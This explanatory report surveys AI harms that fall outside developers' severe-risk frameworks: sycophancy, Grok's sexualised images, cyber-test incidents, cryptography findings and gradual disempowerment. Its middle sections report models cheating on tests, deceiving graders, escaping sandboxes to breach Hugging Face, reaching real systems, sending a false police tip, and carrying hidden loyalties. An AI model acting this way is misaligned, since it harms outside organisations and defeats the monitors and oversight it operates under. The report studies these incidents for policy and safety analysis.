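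Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested the causal effects of sycophancy in two experiments with about 1,600 people. Some participants discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and others with a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, which helps explain why OpenAI's trial users had liked the April update. The experiments measured attitudes after brief contact, so they don't show whether sycophancy contributes to psychosis or suicide.

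The evidence supports the claim that chatbot sycophancy affects people's judgement, but it shows only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. The evidence on suicide consists of individual cases and a count of people at risk. This is enough to justify safeguards, but not to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's account there to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothing, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 41 percent, sexualised women.

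The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had generated, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 percent, were sexualised. CCDH counted images of men and children as well as women, which explains some of the gap between the two estimates.

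CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images sexualised children. That figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction. Even the low end would be more than 18,000 images in 11 days. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and nobody can be sure of a person's age from a picture.

It is less clear how many of the 3 million images were non-consensual, because CCDH's count covers sexualised images in general and an image can't show whether its subject agreed to it. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, nonetheless describes all of them as non-consensual. But the requests that Conger and colleagues describe leave little doubt that a great many people had not agreed.

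X restricted the feature on January 14. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs, and that 29 percent of the sampled images of children were still online the next day.

### What xAI's framework covered

xAI (2025) had updated its safety framework on December 30, in the first days of the episode. The framework has two main categories, malicious use and loss of control, as did the version from xAI (2025) in August. Under malicious use, the company concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, large-scale violence and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It does not mention sexual images.

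xAI says that its filters check conversations for steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and that it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on those subjects. For other crimes, xAI relies on a "basic refusal policy", under which its models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime posing "risks of severe harm to others". Under that policy, Grok should have refused requests to undress a child in a photograph. But the framework sets no measurement or release threshold that would have revealed whether Grok refused such requests.

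xAI also presents Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the company can watch what happens in public and respond rapidly. In this case the images appeared in public from the start, and 16 days passed between the beginning of CCDH's sample and the restrictions of January 14.

xAI's framework covers sycophancy and cites OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. xAI tests for sycophancy as a tendency that might make loss of control more likely. The threat model does not cover the harm sycophancy could do to users, who might be persuaded to make a bad decision or stop seeing friends.

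X's annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, should have covered the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law already required X to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it.

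This case challenges the argument that other laws can cover what a capability list omits. The independent experts who drafted Europe's code of practice had relied on that argument when they made such images an optional risk in their third draft. The platform law existed, but X had defined its service in a way that excluded Grok, and xAI's framework dealt with weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

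### Investigations with limited reach

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. The inquiry excludes xAI because the Online Safety Act governs platforms, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It had reached no finding by then, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

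In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without appropriate safeguards, according to Global News' *Grok AI broke Canada’s laws, created 6K sexual deepfakes per hour*. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner recommended suspending the feature until a comprehensive safeguard was in place. The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. The commissioner could not compel them to comply, and the commissioner's office asked for the power to issue orders and fines.

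The European Commission's own investigation was unresolved in early December 2026, but in May EU negotiators had agreed to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and those placed on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. The second category matters for a general chatbot like Grok, which was not designed solely to make such images.

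The ban took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). California's law on catastrophic risk caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Sexual images were never on the main lists of severe AI risks, yet a company can now face a much larger penalty for them than it would in California for breaking its published promises about biological weapons.

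### New protections for chatbot users

Companies and legislators also dealt with emotional dependence and self-harm outside the severe-risk lists. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and similar problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests for future models.

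Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that OpenAI announced that September. The company would strengthen protections for teenagers, let people name trusted contacts and send some conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. The news site Tech Digest reported that OpenAI was also working on parental controls and ways to detect users who are minors.

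American states have written rules for companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. New York's rules, which took effect in November 2025, require operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's governor signed a similar law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, two weeks after signing the law on catastrophic risk. SB 243 also requires operators to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. It covers some of the harms that happen to people one at a time, while the catastrophic risk law covers catastrophes in a single incident.

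Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in Europe have had to tell users that they are AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This may do little about attachment, since Weidinger and colleagues' warning implies that people can stay attached to a system they know is a machine. Ofcom has concentrated on a different problem, children's access to pornography. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes Ofcom's investigation of age checks at Novi, a companion chatbot service.

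None of the latest frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI has a threshold for self-harm, emotional dependence or sexual images. xAI rewrote its framework after the Grok episode. The new version, xAI (2026), took effect on June 30 and adds one risk to the list, harmful manipulation, in wording taken from the European code. The company says it may identify other risks, but its main ones don't include sexual images or dependence.

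### Should these harms be on the same list?

The best argument for keeping these harms separate from dangerous capabilities is that a capability threshold would often trigger stricter rules as the risk fell. Thresholds are meant for dangers that grow as models become more capable. In OpenAI's tests, for example, the newer model handled suicidal users better than the older one. These harms depend more on how a company trains a chatbot to behave, who uses it and for how long.

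Sexual images are also a poor fit, because they don't require an advanced model. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight appeared in images still online, while others turned up on pages linking to undressing tools or in old search results. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. The safety frameworks of a few leading developers would not reach those sites, but a ban on the tools or pressure on payment providers might.

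Companies can also fix a model quickly, which is another reason to treat these harms separately. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy over a weekend and reversed the update by about Tuesday, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. Companies can therefore learn from real use in a way that would be reckless with weapons. But a fix does little for someone already harmed, and a sexual image can keep circulating long after the company corrects the model.

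Severity is a weaker reason for leaving self-harm out. If ChatGPT's answers were the deciding factor in the suicides of one in 500 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, 2,400 people would die, enough to reach OpenAI's main severity threshold. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it could be far lower. Good answers may also prevent deaths. But the risk is worth estimating because so many people are exposed. Even if the deaths reached the threshold, OpenAI's framework would probably exclude them because the harm is gradual.

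OpenAI's own account contains the clearest evidence that general behaviour got less attention because it was reviewed separately from the safety risks the company tracked. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for those risks. The tests that could stop a release were mostly about malicious users. If sycophancy had gone through the same kind of review as the tracked risks, the testers would at least have had a formal way to raise their unease, though the reviewers might still have trusted the good scores.

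The case against xAI's list is less certain, because the company may have paid too little attention to safety of every kind. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and adding a category to the framework would not have made the team larger. Still, xAI's framework covers weapons in enough detail to name individual laboratory steps, and it contains nothing comparable for sexual images, which users could make with only a photograph and a one-sentence request.

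Companies can take these harms seriously without putting them on the same list as biological weapons, but they need to test for them before release, give someone the authority to stop the launch and publish a standard that outsiders can hold them to. OpenAI has promised the first two for ChatGPT's behaviour. When it announced new tests for emotional reliance in October 2025, it did not say what score would block a model's release.

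## Harm during testing and research, before any release

The Grok images and the flattering ChatGPT update reached people through released products, and neither company's list included the harm. OpenAI's list, however, had included cybersecurity since 2023. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for this capability broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

### From a cyber test to a real break-in

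OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous work, to see the most the models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the prototype did most of what followed.

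The models were trying to cheat. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and its creators say that some of them may be impossible. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting around an obstacle in a way nobody intended, and they rarely gave up. Many copies were working at once, and they left notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service that supplied software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

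The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. There they copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

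OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw a model exchanging notes and noticed some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. On July 5, responders found that the models had taken administrator control of the software service. The responders closed the routes they knew about, and cyber testing resumed on July 7. A day later the models found another way out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20.

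OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had applied them mainly to its staff's use of coding models and much less to training and tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own estimate, made afterwards, but it is plausible because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the test's graders. Better monitoring still might not have been enough, since people saw the June alert and let the test continue.

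### Rules that start after the test

Two OpenAI policies were in force that July, the Preparedness Framework of 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI says that together they set out its practices. The Preparedness Framework ties its safeguards for a model rated High to release or large-scale internal use, which arguably leaves out prototype testing.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models it rates Critical. It had given no model that rating by July, and it relies on tests to decide when to give it. The strictest protections therefore start only after tests have shown the need for them. The Governance Framework also offers little help, because its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses is far above anything reported at Hugging Face.

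OpenAI's framework specified in detail what a model had to do to count as High or Critical, but it had no comparable rule for when a test had become dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI could fairly answer that the sandbox was the safeguard, though the sandbox was a matter of internal engineering. The company had put thought into isolating its tests, and it says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

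### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI has since written such a rule. Monitors now cover training and tests of its most advanced models, and the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. If the rule had been in place on June 27, it would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run.

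The company also stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25 and moved risky work into stronger sandboxes with two layers of network isolation. Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, so OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

During that pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but calls that an aspiration for now.

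*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on October 23 OpenAI ended live internet access in its most advanced training. OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack the new containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these holes, but the redesigned system still had them.

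By November 18, OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. These measures cover the stage at which the July breach happened. So far they are set out in blog posts and a technical report, because OpenAI has not finished rewriting the framework.

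### Claude on real websites

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, mostly without having to break out of the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. A model that believes every server it finds is simulated has little reason to hold back. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious.

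When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed the practice.

Anthropic described other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). During tests and internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic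 judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the four break-ins.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form containing a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was the department's site on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

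No capability threshold would have prevented this. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it needed only the ability to fill in a web form, which customers want. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems doesn't cover it either, because that threshold concerns sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* had already used the word "sabotage" specifically to set that danger apart from broader kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy or cheating on tests. The October report was also published separately from the Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy requires.

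Anthropic made its fixes outside the list as well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from late August, describes a filter that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Cutting the connection protects bystanders, but a test on copied pages may not show how a model behaves on the live web, where customers will use it. If no tester ever connects a model to real websites, its first mistakes on them will come after release, when many more copies are running.

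### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A weakness is a shortcut that makes such a problem easier, sometimes only slightly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two weaknesses, neither of which affected any system in use. Researchers had found both with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

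Findings about encryption worried the government more. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

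VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who say all three companies paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). One source dates Anthropic's pause to October.

On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is built to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop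 new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years early.

The statement endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, and it did not mention a pause.

Outsiders still can't judge how serious the findings are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken or break them. Rumours spread that large parts of the internet would be exposed within weeks. Withholding the details is sensible if they would help an attacker, but it means the public has to rely on the word of two companies and a spy agency.

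The NSA is considering further rules, according to Geo News, which might require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and a first look at important results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government should make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on, and said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

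### Does a cyberattack category cover this?

As OpenAI's Critical threshold is worded, a mathematical shortcut does not meet it, at least at first. The threshold refers to working attacks on many hardened systems, or to new kinds of attack that a model plans and carries out itself.

Suppose breaking a cipher takes 2^128 steps, and a very powerful computer performs a billion billion steps a second. The job would take about 11 trillion years. A model then finds a shortcut that reduces the work to 2^100 steps. This is an enormous advance, but the job would still take 40,000 years, so there is no working attack and the threshold is not crossed. If a second shortcut of the same size reduces the work to 2^72 steps, the job takes under 80 minutes, and everyone who uses the cipher is exposed at once. It is therefore more useful to act after the first shortcut than to wait for the second.

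OpenAI's High threshold comes closer, since it covers automating the discovery and use of important security flaws, though a flaw that nobody can yet use doesn't clearly fit. Europe's code of practice covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and a mathematical result could well enable such attacks. California's definition is narrower. For cyberattacks, it requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight, which would not describe researchers studying a cipher with a model's help.

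Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and cryptography isn't among the examples in its nearest entry, on automated research.

The usual safeguards also work poorly for cryptography. Companies guard a model's weights and filter what users ask, on the assumption that the model is the dangerous object. But a few pages of mathematics can be dangerous by themselves, and a spy who copied them wouldn't need the model. This makes the test itself hazardous, because a model that succeeds against a real cipher has produced a real shortcut for attacking it, whereas novices in a biological weapons trial work on a safe imitation and don't create a weapon if they succeed. Testers can reduce this danger by using simplified ciphers or schemes that nobody has adopted yet, as with both of the July results, but such tests provide less evidence about the encryption people depend on.

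### The case that the category worked

A defender of the lists could say that all this shows they are useful. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure a tracked capability, and the unwelcome results helped persuade it to tighten its research security before it released Astra, the model it later rated Critical. The joint statement makes a similar argument about cryptography. The companies test their models before release, and finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace what it affects.

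Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is already choosing and testing new standards. If the old methods are flawed, it is better to find out during a planned replacement.

The defence is largely right for OpenAI's cyber tests. Without the category, the company would have had less reason to measure what its models could do, and attackers might have found out first. But the category did not protect Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

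The link is weaker for cryptography. The joint statement does not credit either company's framework with prompting the tests, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold on its list when it made its discoveries. The pressure to pause came from the NSA. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this hidden are not entirely clear.

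## Concentrated power, lost work and gradual loss of human influence

Investigators traced the Hugging Face breach to particular models, and the undressed photographs came from one product, but some harms from AI might not be traceable to particular systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This Google DeepMind paper leaves structural risks out of its scope, as did the 2023 paper on the nine capabilities.

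There are three arguments about how such harm could come about: a small group could use AI to take power, institutions could stop depending on people, or AI could replace much of human work. A seizure of power fits the definition least well, because particular people plan it and it may happen on a particular date. But its success depends on armies, courts and rival companies at least as much as on any AI model.

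### Taking power with fewer helpers

In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders, officials who keep offices open and engineers who keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, and a plotter who expects refusals may never try. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove this obstacle.

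Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to concentrated power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which ministries and armies would then install. Or a few people could have sole use of a far more capable model for some months, and use it to plan strategy, find security flaws or design weapons.

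Making AI more obedient does not remove this danger. An army of machines that always obey would carry out an illegal order that soldiers might refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for making AI follow people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They take the danger from AI with its own goals just as seriously, and think some methods could in principle reduce that danger without making misuse worse.

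The strongest objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Courts, legislators, rival companies and foreign governments could use similar systems to uncover a plot or resist it. A country would also have to automate much of its army and civil service before anyone could do without human soldiers and officials, which would take years and be hard to hide. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could suddenly take over a country. They are less reassuring about a head of state who already commands the army and can buy the systems legally. They also don't rule out a hidden loyalty, because a country could automate its army openly and still not know whom the machines would obey.

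No known coup has worked this way, so the evidence concerns only parts of the argument. Astra sometimes carried out sabotage undetected in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that a hidden loyalty might be hard to find. Access to Claude Mythos Preview is already exclusive, as was access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Anthropic and OpenAI had good safety reasons for these limits, but keeping a dangerous capability from the public also means that fewer people have it.

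Capability tests could measure many of the skills that someone plotting to seize power would want. One is political strategy, which was among the nine dangerous capabilities listed in May 2023 but is not on the current lists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Testers could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it. But a model would get the same score whether several people at the company must approve its use or the chief executive has a private, unmonitored copy.

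### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do. It starts with two reasons institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which is easier to overlook, is that institutions need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70 percent, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has given governments a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights.

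If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't, and states will face similar pressure from rival states. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and strikes and boycotts have less effect.

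Changes in one area then weaken resistance in another. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the profits to lobby against limits on it. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than today and still vote, but have little influence over what happens. In the extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

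The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process. It warns that governments living on taxes from AI would likewise lose their reason to look after people without work, and it recommends passing the token tax before that happens. But a token tax would itself give the state an income independent of its citizens, so their welfare would depend heavily on whether the law guaranteed them a share. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has a large oil income and a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil.

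In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, such as a political movement against automation. This is a little unfair, because they consider attempts to protect people's economic power through the state and explain why these might fail. But they don't show that resistance would usually lose.

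Europe's ban on undressing tools and the American rules for companion chatbots partly support Jedlička. But in those cases legislators could point to particular victims. People would find it harder to organise against a slow decline in how much a government needs its citizens.

Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Kulveit and colleagues also expect expectations to matter. If young people stop training as accountants because they think AI will take those jobs, employers will soon have to use AI.

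There is little direct evidence of gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a related problem on a smaller scale in real chatbot use, where someone's work with a chatbot may express values that are not their own. If people working this way outcompete people working alone, more of the economy could drift away from what people want. This might link individual conversations to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't establish that the larger change is happening.

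The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most authoritative review, and more than 100 experts helped prepare it, including nominees from over 30 countries. It describes how small losses of autonomy might add up until they damage institutions, but calls this "highly speculative" and finds that methods for detecting it are lacking. It has better evidence about effects on individuals. In one study, clinicians became worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it.

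*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents people's effective influence as a number from 0 to 1. This shorthand doesn't specify who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest. The paper also makes the useful point that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, since people depend on power stations without taking orders from them. Capability tests, like this number, give an incomplete picture. A test could show that a model can do a tax inspector's job, but not whether the government would then care less about taxpayers.

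### Lost work and lower wages

Large-scale loss of work would hurt people even if governments stayed responsive, but better AI does not automatically cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. If a translation agency's ten translators become 25 percent more productive, eight of them can do the work of ten. Two may lose their jobs, but if lower prices bring in 25 percent more orders, the agency still needs all ten.

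Translators who lose their jobs can look for other work, as people did after earlier waves of automation, but AI might do that work more cheaply too. Wages and employment could then fall across the economy, while more income went to the owners of AI companies and other capital.

The main argument against expecting this comes from history. Earlier automation caused serious hardship for the people it displaced, but wages later grew strongly for many workers. Whether that happens again depends on whether new kinds of work appear that people can do better or more cheaply than AI. Economists disagree about this, in large part because they make different assumptions about how much AI will eventually be able to do.

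The early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points in different directions:

- **Overall employment:** national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship with AI use or exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could affect.
- **Young workers:** several studies found falling employment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. A British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.
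- **Freelancers:** four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. In another study, demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

The findings about young workers are the most worrying, but they don't prove that AI was responsible, because employers often cut junior hiring first when business slows for any reason. The national studies are only mildly reassuring. All this evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

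Tests of AI on real work tasks can help show which occupations may change first. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, compares models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such tests may not reliably predict effects on jobs or wages. One reason is that the effect depends on which part of a job AI takes over. Automating the expert tasks tends to let more people do the job for lower pay, while automating the simpler tasks tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs.

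### A benefits agency with three AI tools

Suppose an agency decides a million disability claims a year. Each of its 2,000 caseworkers handles 500 claims and spends a little over three hours on each one. Over several years, the agency buys three AI tools from different companies. One summarises medical files, another recommends a decision, and the third drafts letters and replies to appeals. None can build a weapon, break into a network or automate AI research, so none comes near a threshold on any company's list.

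The agency fires nobody but stops replacing people who leave, until 500 caseworkers remain. Each caseworker now signs 2,000 decisions a year, with about 48 minutes per decision. The second tool wrongly recommends refusing 20,000 claims a year, and the caseworkers catch half of these mistakes, so 10,000 people are wrongly refused. If the old system wrongly refused 15,000, the agency has become cheaper to run and more accurate.

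The losses are harder to see. A minister who wanted to slow down claims from a region that voted against the government once had to send the instruction through hundreds of caseworkers, any of whom could object or call a journalist. Now a few managers could do it by changing a setting. The remaining staff may no longer know how to decide a difficult claim without the tools, so a strike would achieve little and returning to the old system would take years.

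Each supplier could test its own tool thoroughly and find nothing wrong. If one supplier left the market, the agency would buy a replacement from another. Only someone who examined the whole agency would see the change.

An inspector could do that by recording how often caseworkers overrule the tools, or by having the agency work without the tools for a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which check whether staff trust AI too much. The inspector could, for example, insert wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers catch. The drill should take place under a normal workload, because participants in an experiment with 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

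The same approach could work for labour markets. Researchers could combine records of which firms adopt AI with data on hiring, pay and what happens to people who leave. This would show effects only after they had begun, but gradual harms leave some time to respond if someone is collecting the data.

### What the lists and frameworks say

The current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have no threshold for seizing power, gradual disempowerment or job losses. Anthropic comes closest to one for seizing power, because its threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also wants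 developers to show that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

These measures address hidden loyalties and exclusive access quite directly, but they are only recommendations, and the policy doesn't specify a test of whether an insider could seize power. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude forbids Claude to help anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society. That rule could stop an ordinary user, but someone with the authority to retrain Claude could remove the rule.

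Europe's code of practice includes concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes among its examples of further risks, but prescribes no tests for them. Other parts of the text in *AI Act Documents* apply well to gradual disempowerment. They tell companies to consider whether a risk grows with the number of users, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse, and they count interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk.

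The code's link to advanced capabilities doesn't fit this case, because the benefits agency could have used fairly ordinary models. Loss of control, a required category, doesn't fit either, because it concerns control over a model. The agency could switch off any of its tools at any time, but it could no longer manage without them.

The single-incident rule in California and New York is even less suited to gradual harm. California's exemption for lawful federal activity could also apply if a leader took power through a series of legal orders.

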